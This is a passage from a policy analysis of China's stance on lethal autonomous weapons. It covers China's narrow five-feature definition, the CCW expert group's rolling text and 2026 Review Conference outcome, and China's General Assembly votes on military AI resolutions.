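Critics have focused on how easily a weapon can fall outside China's definition. Kania observed in 2018 that a failsafe for shutting the weapon down would be enough to exclude it, as would a limited human role combined with some ability to tell legitimate targets from others. She thought a ban on these terms could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise every weapon it didn't cover. She also found a much wider definition in a 2011 dictionary of Chinese military terms, which describes an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

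Eight years later Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, made much the same complaint in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He calls China's position remarkably narrow and reports that it did not change through the 2025 sessions. He argues that a weapon could fall outside the ban and still fail to distinguish civilians reliably in a cluttered setting. He adds that responsibility is harder to assign when a system acts largely on its own with loosely defined human involvement.

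In March 2026 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group demonstrated Atlas, a system in which one operator directs up to 96 drones. The company claims that the drones can tell targets apart, divide up tasks and strike on their own, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026). If they can tell targets apart, that alone puts Atlas outside the ban China proposes, whatever the operator can do.

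The existing weapon closest to having all five features is probably the old-fashioned landmine. It can kill, nobody controls it once soldiers have laid it, many types cannot be switched off, and it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. It lacks only the ability to learn, so requiring evolution helps China by separating future AI weapons from the mines it has declined to give up. But the requirement also limits the ban to a machine that few commanders would want. Kania noted that the Chinese military prizes centralised control and hesitates to trust even its own officers with much independence. Such a military would lose little by renouncing a weapon it could neither direct nor recall. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a treaty limited to weapons with all five features would mostly repeat an existing prohibition.

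Chinese diplomats dispute that the definition is narrow. Researchers quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons* judge that it sets an "extremely high threshold", but the Chinese delegates they interviewed expected rapid advances to make weapons with no human oversight a reality soon, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. That expectation answers part of the criticism, because a ban meant to come before a weapon exists does not need a current example. It does not explain why a weapon with no human oversight should also have to be indiscriminate before anyone bans it.

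A better defence is that a narrow ban may be attainable. The blinding laser protocol is also narrow, since it doesn't ban rangefinders and other military lasers, and China, Russia and the United States all joined it. Governments could also widen a narrow protocol later, as they did when they strengthened the CCW's rules on mines in 1996. The comparison with lasers is imperfect, though, because in 1995 the Chinese arms maker Norinco was already marketing a laser that could damage eyesight, the ZM-87. Nobody has shown a comparable product with all five of the features China lists.

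China also answers that countries would still regulate acceptable weapons. In the 2022 paper it asked them to restrain their own research, train the people who build and operate the weapons, keep humans involved throughout a weapon's life, and set stricter or looser rules according to its type and risk. Together these measures would matter more than the ban, because they would apply to weapons that armies actually have. But China left countries to choose their measures "based on their own national situation", with international exchanges of case studies and good practice. It also suggested that governments consider agreeing on ethical norms first. Outsiders would have no way to tell whether a country had followed its own rules. Mako points out that China, as a party to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, must review the legality of new weapons but discloses very little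 about how it does so. He finds that other major powers are not much more open about the autonomous weapons they are building.

### The two-tier approach

Most governments that want new rules also favour two tiers, but they disagree with China about where to divide them. In 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. They would have regulated the rest to preserve human responsibility and "appropriate human control". Their ban was also narrow, since almost any army can identify a commander who ordered the launch, but unlike China's, it did not require a weapon to be indiscriminate or able to learn.

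The experts' group in Geneva has since worked from a draft that diplomats call the rolling text, which its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revises regularly. By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of it, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), any one of several grounds makes using a weapon unlawful. Armies may not use a LAWS that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law, or one whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires in the circumstances.

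Under the last ground, whether a weapon is lawful depends on where and how an army uses it, whereas China's test depends almost entirely on how the machine works. The tank-hunting munition with an abort link would be lawful if its crew kept to the law and suitably limited its targets, its flying time and the area it searched. The munition without the link might be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful over a town. The drafters also wanted states to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time or that it can destroy or disable itself, so a timer could replace the radio link. China's description of an acceptable weapon is stricter here, because it requires that a human be able to suspend the weapon at any time.

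The learning swarm meets the drafters' standards least well. The drafters asked states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and they specifically mentioned real-time machine learning. If the swarm changed its own criteria for choosing targets, its commander could hardly anticipate its effects, and using it would be unlawful even if it did not attack at random. China would ban the swarm only if it had also become indiscriminate.

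The rolling text also has weaknesses. Its measures on deactivation and learning are only things states "should" do, and its prohibitions largely restate existing law. In March 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked that the text clarify how the law applies to autonomous weapons as well as restate it, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. States would also conduct their own legal reviews and share their practices only voluntarily, so outsiders would find it nearly as hard to check compliance as under China's plan.

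China is closer to the majority on the role of people. Varella reports that at the March session the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. China has used "human control" in its papers since at least 2021. The term is as vague as Fu Cong's later call for humans to hold final decision-making power. For example, an operator with a recall button for 96 drones may have control in some sense but be unable to judge what each one is about to hit.

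### The dispute over "lethal"

China has also tried to limit the weapons under discussion by keeping the word "lethal". Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 China was one of a few states, with Israel, Russia and the United States, that insisted on the word because it appears in the group's title and mandate. Most states wanted to delete it because they feared a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy objects without killing anyone. They also argued that death results from how someone uses a weapon. Stop Killer Robots likewise describes lethality as an effect rather than a characteristic.

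China had explained its reasons more fully in 2022. It argued that much of the technology has civilian uses, so a wider discussion would draw more objections from countries and make agreement harder. It also saw no humanitarian concern in a highly autonomous drone that only gathers intelligence. That is a fair point, but negotiators could exclude such drones by limiting the talks to weapons, lethal or not.

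China went further and argued that discussions going beyond lethality would be contrary to the CCW's goal. That is difficult to maintain, because the CCW protocol that China treats as its model bans lasers that blind people rather than kill them.

In practice, the word "lethal" may exclude fewer weapons than either side thinks. China defined lethality by what a weapon carries, so a drone with a large enough warhead is lethal even when it hits an empty radar station. The weapons most likely to fall outside the definition are those not built to kill, such as a drone that fires rubber bullets or jams communications. The Geneva group's rolling text keeps "lethal" in the name, as China wanted, but removes much of its effect by adding a sentence based on a Red Cross suggestion. Under that sentence, a system still counts as a LAWS even if an army can use it in ways that cause no deaths, for instance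 to injure people or damage objects.

The group's description of a LAWS is wider than China's in another way. Shortly before the group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, in den Bosch said the working characterization depended on what a system "is capable of", not on its intended purpose, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A munition that can find and strike a tank unaided would therefore count as a LAWS even while its crew is ready to stop it, though it would not have counted under China's 2018 definition. China evidently did not block the wider description, but this is a modest concession because the description does not itself ban any weapon.

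### What China has added since 2022

In its more recent papers, China has written a lot about principles and very little about particular weapons. In April 2025 it answered the UN's request for views on military AI with *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*. China proposed testing systems by level of risk and managing them in tiers. It repeated that weapons must be under human control and that humans bear final responsibility, but did not list any weapons to ban.

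In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, with a short section on military AI. The government wrote that people, not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war, and that human control is needed "to prevent unauthorized actions". That phrase suggests the government is as worried about machines disobeying as about harm to civilians. It also promised not to enter an AI arms race, but said it was advancing its own military use of AI in line with global trends and the needs of national defence. It did not mention the five features or the division into acceptable and unacceptable weapons.

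The same white paper is far more concrete about outer space. In that section, China called a legally binding agreement "the fundamental solution" to an arms race and cited a draft treaty it first submitted with Russia in 2008. For military AI, China asked only for an inclusive international mechanism and a governance framework based on broad consensus. It has never published a comparable draft treaty on autonomous weapons.

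The same month, China sent CCW members a *Working paper* (2025) that cited its 2021 paper on military AI and another on AI ethics as examples of its proposals, but not the 2022 paper. China may have preferred its more general documents for a short text mostly about landmines and the convention as a whole. It has not withdrawn the five-feature test, and Mako treats it as current policy. But if China were eager to have its definition adopted, it would probably have mentioned it a year before the conference that was to decide the next steps.

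China has also added a condition to its support for a treaty. In October 2025 its delegation told the General Assembly's First Committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and that countries should first agree on how to characterise the weapons and on the scope of regulation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The following month it abstained on a resolution urging faster progress. Settling the scope is usually a large part of negotiating a treaty, though it is reasonable to want to know what the treaty will cover beforehand. The consensus report of September 2026, which followed three years of work on a common description, makes it harder for China to cite the lack of an agreed characterisation as a reason to wait. The five features now matter most for deciding the scope of a ban, which remains open.

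## The 2026 Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Six months after Wang's speeches, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave their experts two more years to write an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. A large majority had wanted to negotiate a treaty, but Russia refused and the United States preferred a non-binding text. China welcomed the experts' work, asked for a next step that everyone could accept, and said little in public about what the rules should contain.

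### The experts' mandate and the rolling text

From 2024 to 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on a request from CCW members for "elements of an instrument", which left the nature of the instrument open. The group's Dutch chair called this a "carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. An element, such as a definition or a rule on testing, could go into either a treaty or a voluntary code. Governments that opposed a treaty could therefore join the work without conceding that one would follow, while those that wanted one could hope to turn the elements into its articles.

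The chair, Robert in den Bosch, drew up the rolling text in 2024 from proposals that governments made at the first session. He divided it into numbered boxes, which delegations discussed one at a time. By the end it covered five subjects: which weapons count as LAWS, how humanitarian law applies to them, what control and judgment people must exercise, how to reduce risks from design to use, and who is responsible for the results. The group met formally for ten days in each of the three years.

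The GGE on LAWS opened the December 2025 version of its text with the rule that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Negotiators often use this rule because it lets them concede one point in return for another. But it also meant that any delegation could reopen a paragraph in the final week, even if it had left that paragraph alone for two years.

### Context-appropriate human control and judgment

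The most contested part of the text concerned what people must do when a weapon chooses its own targets. In den Bosch submitted a paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in 2025, and Reaching Critical Will includes it in *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The phrase combines wording from "meaningful human control", which campaigners have long asked for, and "appropriate levels of human judgment", which appears in the US Defense Department's directive.

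Judgment here means a person's decision about whether the law permits an attack, given the target and the civilians nearby. Control means the ability to carry out that decision, for example by limiting where a weapon can fly or by calling it back. An army can have one without the other. An officer who spends 20 seconds reviewing a name before approving a strike controls the strike but has hardly judged whether it is lawful. A commander who studies a target area for days and then launches a munition that may drift into the next town has used judgment but lacks control.

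"Context-appropriate" means that the amount of both depends on the situation. A ship's crew may let an automatic gun fire at incoming missiles over open sea, where there are few civilians and no time to approve each shot. Letting the gun fire automatically in a harbour full of ferries would be reckless. The main argument for the phrase is that a fixed standard would be too strict for the ship or too loose for the harbour. Its weakness is that the military using the weapon decides what the context requires, and few outsiders will know enough about the attack to disagree.

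At informal talks early in 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and any system that did not allow this kind of control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants also complained that the December draft left out earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. In March the United States objected to the term "human control" altogether.

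The final report kept the word "control". When in den Bosch presented it, he said it required control and human judgment and specified how people exercise them, according to an automatic transcript of the 8 September meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The United States joined the consensus on the report despite its objection in March.

### What the experts kept and cut in September

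In den Bosch opened the final session on 31 August by reminding delegations that their task was to formulate a set of elements, "nothing less, but also nothing more" (United Nations, 2026). By then most CCW members wanted to go further. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the monitoring group Automated Decision Research, counted 76 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. These governments had endorsed drafts that existed between May 2025 and the first day of the session, not the text that delegations adopted at the end of the week.

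*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions, according to two diplomatic sources who spoke to Reuters. A senior diplomat said that the American position had hardened over the previous six months and that Washington favoured something closer to guidelines than a treaty. Russia, India and Turkey supported that view. Washington had also formally asked at least six governments for their backing on the draft. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that the Americans were trying to reach consensus, which is plausible because a government that only wanted the talks to fail would not need to lobby.

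The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, although the official date is the 4th. Three days later, Austria's delegate complained that "a few delegations", which he did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

The clearest loss was a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued in a working paper that this ban had wide support but did not reach the final text, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a detailed Japanese account of the talks. The December draft had contained a limited version, which made it unlawful to use a weapon whose effects an army could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. According to in den Bosch, the final text kept a requirement that people can understand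 the weapon's use and anticipated effects, which he described as the basis for measures to reduce risk. Anyone arguing that the learning swarm in the previous section is unlawful would now have to rely mainly on the general rules of humanitarian law.

The United States or Russia probably asked for this cut. China had its own reason to defend the ban, because unforeseen learning is one of the five features in its test, but its delegates did not mention the cut when they welcomed the report.

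The experts also kept a good deal. 日本時事新聞 lists these measures among those they set out for complying with the law:

- Armies should operate LAWS under responsible human command and control.
- They should suitably limit the scale of an operation, the types of target, its duration and its area.
- They should be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible.
- They should guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily.

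The experts added that nobody can transfer responsibility for using such a weapon to a machine.

Their description of a LAWS excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the specific target and timing. A cruise missile that a crew sends to a particular building at a particular hour is therefore not a LAWS, however much software guides it. A Harpy is one, because the people who launch it don't choose which radar it attacks.

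Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the report as "significantly watered down" but says it left open the possibility of more in November. The ICRC was more specific, arguing that the group had failed to agree on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result", with some reason, because governments that had disagreed for a decade about what they were discussing now had a common description of it. Austria's delegate said the outcome was "quite below our expectations" but still a solid basis for a treaty.

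### What China said in September

Two days after the experts finished, CCW members met again to prepare for the Seventh Review Conference, where they decide on future work every five years. China spoke first in the general debate on 7 September. According to the automatic transcript, titled the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), the Chinese delegate praised the CCW as an irreplaceable part of conventional arms control and cited Xi's Global Governance Initiative. He favoured new rules for emerging technologies and hoped for "a commonly acceptable plan of work" based on the experts' report.

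On 8 September China welcomed the report and supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW. It expected the Review Conference to arrive at "a mutually acceptable mandate" through "consensus-based negotiations". These negotiations were to agree on the mandate, and China left open whether the mandate itself should be to negotiate a treaty.

Other delegations stated their positions much more plainly. Sri Lanka, which spoke right after China on 7 September, asked for an explicit mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument that would ban weapons operating outside human control. Panama wanted a sixth CCW protocol. Austria warned that another mandate limited to deliberation would solve nothing. Russia, by contrast, wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions", saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions, and thought states should choose their own forms of human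 control.

China's wording was compatible with all of these except perhaps Russia's rejection of new rules. Its delegates did not mention a treaty, a ban, the five features or human control in either statement. They were also fairly quiet in the experts' meetings. Automated Decision Research names 25 countries that made five or more statements in March 2026, and China is not among them. By the last morning of the final session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more. China does not have the staff shortages that often keep small delegations quiet, and it may have been content with where the talks were going.

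### Three plans for the next mandate

Governments arrived in November with very different ideas of what the experts should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed in October that the group negotiate a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, proposed on 23 October that the group take two years instead, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States submitted its own plan on 4 November.

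| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted in November | Instrument, legal status undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven countries argued that governments should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating rather than repeat the same discussion. On 22 October, fifty states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

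Washington argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. The United States also argued in its paper that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, as 日本時事新聞 reports. The point about speed has some merit, since a treaty can take years to enter into force. But it is hard to reconcile with a timetable under which the first version would appear three years after the treaty talks were supposed to begin.

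UN human rights chief Volker Türk pressed for a treaty on the eve of the meeting. He wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The ICRC named nearly the same two prohibitions as issues the negotiators still had to settle.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

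The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute about observers, described in Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). In September, Russia had told the preparatory meeting that campaign groups and other non-governmental bodies had no automatic right to speak, and that some had abused their place to make political accusations against member states. It let them take part in that meeting only, and said this set no precedent. In November it blocked the agenda. According to 日本時事新聞, the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and members could not formally review the convention, as a review conference is meant to do.

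Early in the week, a clear majority still backed Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published a count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the drafting closely and describes the last two days in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

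By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the plan were in square brackets, which mark wording that at least one delegation does not accept. One alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the verbs of the expiring mandate, and one to "protocol" was "instrument or instruments". A new sentence suggested that the result would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and would develop new rules only "where necessary".

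On Friday afternoon, a compromise calling for negotiations on a "framework protocol" appeared on screen in a closed meeting. According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is already a framework to which members attach protocols. Delegates said privately that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

During the night the governments that wanted a treaty gave up one phrase after another. The "framework protocol" became an ordinary protocol, and then an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions but was presumed to be a protocol. They then dropped that presumption too, and under the text at about two in the morning the experts were to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

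By that point the text no longer included a promise of a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second objection is striking because the CCW's title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

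The talks ended just before five on Saturday morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report. On the final day, Egypt's delegation had shouted at the chair in protest at the exclusion of several non-members from the negotiations.

Accounts differ on how far the United States was responsible for this. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia and believes both got what they wanted. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian said that Russia was deliberately filibustering while the Americans looked for a text that everyone could accept. Both accounts may be true. The United States had argued openly for a non-binding document, so it would have had little reason to defend the word "protocol", and it did not need to object as long as Russia did.

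### The mandate to 2028

The conference instructed the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (quoted by Løvold). According to 日本時事新聞's account of the final document, the instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to LAWS and how states should carry them out, again without prejudging its nature. The experts will examine how existing law applies, what would help governments comply, and whether the law needs to be codified or developed further. They will also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether CCW members should adopt it as a "binding protocol". The conference also formally endorsed the September elements.

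The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will report progress to the annual meeting of CCW members on 10–12 November 2027, and the group will submit its report to the 2028 meeting. The UN puts the cost of ten days of meetings at $348,700. The next review conference is in 2031.

According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, thought governments had only postponed the matter for two more years. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but called the overwhelming support for negotiations a strong signal.

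Nakamitsu's reading is right if the new mandate is compared with the old one, since the experts previously had to collect elements and now have to turn them into a document in less time. But the campaigners are right about how it compares with the text that most governments supported on the Tuesday, and about the Secretary-General's target, since António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026.

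The word "elaborate" matters less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a binding treaty in 2024. The word "instrument" does not rule out a binding treaty either. In 2002 CCW members told their experts to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded shells and other remnants of war, and a year later they adopted it as a binding protocol. But the cybercrime committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, and the 2002 experts at least had a mandate to negotiate. The new group has neither, and it would need Russia and the United States to accept in 2028 what they would not accept in 2026.

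### China at the Review Conference

China, Iran, and European and NATO states expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol at the conference, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian report. If the summary is accurate, China sided with the majority. Løvold does not name China among the governments that weakened the text.

But "support or willingness" covers everything from leading the campaign to promising not to object. The same summary lists Britain, France and Germany among countries that resisted being bound by a new law and advocated a non-binding agreement, although France and Germany had joined the October call for a strict negotiating mandate, so a government could evidently appear on both sides in the same month. China was not one of the seven countries that proposed a one-year negotiation, and three weeks before the decision it had abstained on a General Assembly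 draft calling for negotiations.

Willingness to accept a protocol would be consistent with China's conditional support for a binding instrument and with its view, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in October 2025, that the CCW is the most appropriate forum. It would also be consistent with a decision to let the other powers argue. Because the last bargaining took place in private, China's general position is easier to establish than how hard China pushed for it.

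According to Bot Mutiny, the United States said that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons in meetings that same week. An understanding between them would probably do more to advance a treaty than another statement in Geneva. Despite their discussion, the United States remained reluctant at the conference to accept binding rules.

The mandate the conference adopted fits the description China gave in September. It builds on the experts' report, continues the work within the CCW, and was acceptable to everyone. It also follows Wang's request in May that Security Council members not force through contentious proposals. Although the outcome contains no guardrail, China can therefore present it as a success for its approach.

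### What the consensus rule lets governments do

Consensus in the CCW means that no member formally objects, so one government can block a protocol that 127 others want. The most recent CCW protocol dates from 2003. In September, Panama complained about the "instrumentalization of consensus as a power of a veto", and Sri Lanka asked members not to let the rule block progress.

Russia could have let the others write a protocol and then declined to join it, as 17 of the CCW's 128 members have done with the protocol on blinding lasers. Instead it fought over single words, which suggests it expected a protocol to matter even to countries that did not join. A treaty gives other governments, courts and campaigners a standard to cite, and it can make a weapon harder to sell or to use alongside allies.

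The United States and Japan have both defended the consensus rule. The United States told the September meeting that the CCW brings together the necessary expertise and "all of the key countries". Japan made a similar case for rules that the major powers share. But the rule brings those countries into the talks by giving each of them a veto, and some take part in order to have that veto.

Russia's expected objection makes it hard to tell where other governments stand. Once everyone knows that Russia will object, a country can praise a treaty without having to sign one, pay for one or change any weapon it is building. A country that privately dislikes the idea can stay silent and let Russia take the blame. Because the CCW did not vote, there is no record of which governments would have accepted which terms.

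This makes it hard to tell how serious China's support is. China may have wanted a protocol in November and been blocked by Russia, or it may have been willing to accept one only because it could count on Russia to block it. Stronger evidence would be a step with some downside for China, such as sponsoring a mandate to negotiate, tabling a draft treaty, or criticising Russia by name for blocking one. China will have several chances to do so at the experts' meetings in 2027. It has already had to take a position in the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution over Russian objections.

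## How China voted on military AI in the General Assembly

In the votes closest to Wang's speeches, China supported UN discussion of military AI in general but not a push for negotiations on autonomous weapons. On 1 December 2025 it voted for a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain and abstained on one about lethal autonomous weapons systems. On 29 October 2026, five months after the speeches, it abstained again when 163 states called for negotiations on these systems.

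These votes are a useful check on the speeches. A minister chooses his own words, but a delegate has to vote yes, no or abstain on a text that other governments wrote, and the UN publishes each country's vote. Assembly resolutions on disarmament are not binding, so a yes vote does not oblige a country to do anything. An abstention is harder to interpret. The Assembly counts only votes for and against when it works out a majority, so China's abstentions did not make the LAWS texts harder to pass.

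### Two series of resolutions

Austria led the sponsors of the LAWS resolutions from 2023 to 2025. In resolution 78/241 (2023), the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on these weapons. It also put the subject on the following year's agenda, as Stop Killer Robots noted. Egypt's delegate, who voted in favour, told the First Committee that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). In resolution 79/62 (2024), the Assembly called two days of talks in New York. Stop Killer Robots welcomed them as the first to include all states in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*.

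In Resolution 80/57 (2025), the Assembly stated the goal more directly, calling on CCW members to work towards completing their elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". This time it arranged no new talks of its own and only encouraged "further exchanges". Bruun and colleagues infer that governments were waiting to see what the experts in Geneva would produce in 2026.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the other series of resolutions, on AI in the military domain. In resolution 79/239 (2024), the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on military AI other than LAWS, and in resolution 80/58 (2025) it convened three days of informal exchanges to discuss his findings. The plan included no steps towards a treaty. The Dutch delegate described it as a gradual approach without "a fixed endpoint", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *First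 Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

Some supporters found the military AI text too weak. Mexico voted for it but complained that some had resisted clear references to human control. It also disliked the repeated phrase "responsible use" because governments had never agreed on what it meant. Egypt also voted in favour, but argued that the sponsors should not have given the opportunities of military AI the same weight as its dangers.

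### The votes of December 2025

The table shows the last votes before Wang's speeches and the first LAWS vote after them.

| Vote | For, against, abstaining | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAWS, full Assembly, December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Abstained | No | No |
| Military AI, full Assembly, December 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Yes | No | No |
| LAWS, First Committee, October 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Abstained | No | No |

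Small changes in the vote totals mean little because they often depend on which delegations were present. In 2024, the LAWS resolution received 161 yes votes in committee and 166 in the full Assembly, where the five additional supporters included Botswana and Grenada, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

The United States had voted for the LAWS resolution in 2024. Bruun and colleagues attribute its switch partly to the change of administration, worsening relations between states and objections to the wording. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), the US delegate said that the United States strongly supported the experts' work in Geneva, but that the language on future negotiations went beyond what CCW members had agreed. The delegate also called the New York talks of May 2025 unhelpful.

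The American objection to the military AI resolution was broader. The delegate said that the Trump administration would reject every UN effort "to assert control over AI", and that this text risked leading to central control over the technology and over American "war fighters". The United States was willing to discuss the subject with other countries outside the UN. The resolution provided only for three days of talks, so the United States was objecting to where they might lead.

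Russia had opposed the earlier resolutions in both series. It argued that existing law fully covers LAWS and that such weapons can make fewer errors than human operators. It said the military AI text promoted an "exclusively Western approach" built on the idea of responsible use, and suggested that governments could discuss the subject at no extra cost in the existing UN Disarmament Commission. On the same day in November, the First Committee also adopted a text on AI in nuclear command by a much narrower margin, 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

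### China's explanation for abstaining

After the committee vote on 6 November 2025, China gave two reasons for abstaining on the LAWS text, according to the UN's automatic transcript. The first was that the CCW was the right forum, experts there were making progress, and the priority was to "avoid any disruption". The second was that the sponsors continued to overlook lethality, which China called the core element. In China's view, they confused LAWS with autonomous weapons in general, which widened and complicated the subject.

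The concern about disruption does not explain much. The sponsors had not tried to move the work out of the CCW, and the Assembly addressed the paragraph on negotiations directly to CCW members. Other governments with the same concern voted in favour. Before the vote, the United Kingdom, speaking for fifteen countries including Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, insisted that any negotiations take place in the CCW, with no outcome decided in advance. Bruun and colleagues list only two of the fifteen, Poland and Türkiye, among the abstainers in December, and none voted against. India also regards the CCW as the appropriate forum, but it voted for the resolution. It abstained on only one paragraph, because it considers human rights law outside the First Committee's remit.

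China abstained on the whole text and on all eleven paragraphs that the committee voted on separately, though it could have done the same as India. One of these paragraphs, which no country voted against, expressed concern that autonomous weapons could start an arms race, cause miscalculation and spread to armed groups. Chinese officials had already given much the same warnings, and Fu Cong repeated two of them to the Security Council the following September.

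The objection about lethality may explain this odd vote. The paragraph on the arms race referred to "autonomous weapons systems" without the word "lethal", as did another affirming that international law applies to them. China was trying to keep "lethal" in the Geneva text at the time, and diplomats often avoid endorsing a term that opponents could quote back at them in later negotiations. The objection applies less to the paragraph on future negotiations, because it concerned elements that the Geneva experts were already drafting under a mandate limited to lethal autonomous weapons systems.

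China also made a firmer commitment in its explanation than in its speech to the same committee a month earlier. In October China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had said it would support a binding instrument when conditions were mature. In November the delegate said that states should settle what distinguishes LAWS from other weapons and then negotiate a binding instrument. The resolution China abstained on asked for less than this, because it did not require the instrument to be binding. China and the sponsors disagreed mostly about timing. The sponsors wanted to settle the definition and prepare for negotiations at the same time, while China wanted to settle the definition first.

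### Why China supported one resolution and not the other

China did not speak about the military AI resolution at the meeting where the committee adopted it, so its reasons for voting yes must be inferred. The co-sponsors that Bruun and colleagues name do not include China.

Rivalry with the United States does not explain the difference well, because the United States opposed both resolutions and China could have set itself apart by voting for both. Nor does the idea that China supports only what every major power can accept. China's caution about the LAWS text fits Wang's request in May that the Security Council avoid forcing through contentious proposals, but China supported the military AI resolution even though Russia and the United States voted against it.

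China seems to object to a broad subject mainly when the discussion might lead to a binding rule, because every category of weapon discussed could end up in the treaty. It complained that the LAWS sponsors had widened the discussion from lethal autonomous weapons to all autonomous weapons, but breadth alone can't explain the complaint, since military AI is a far broader subject than either.

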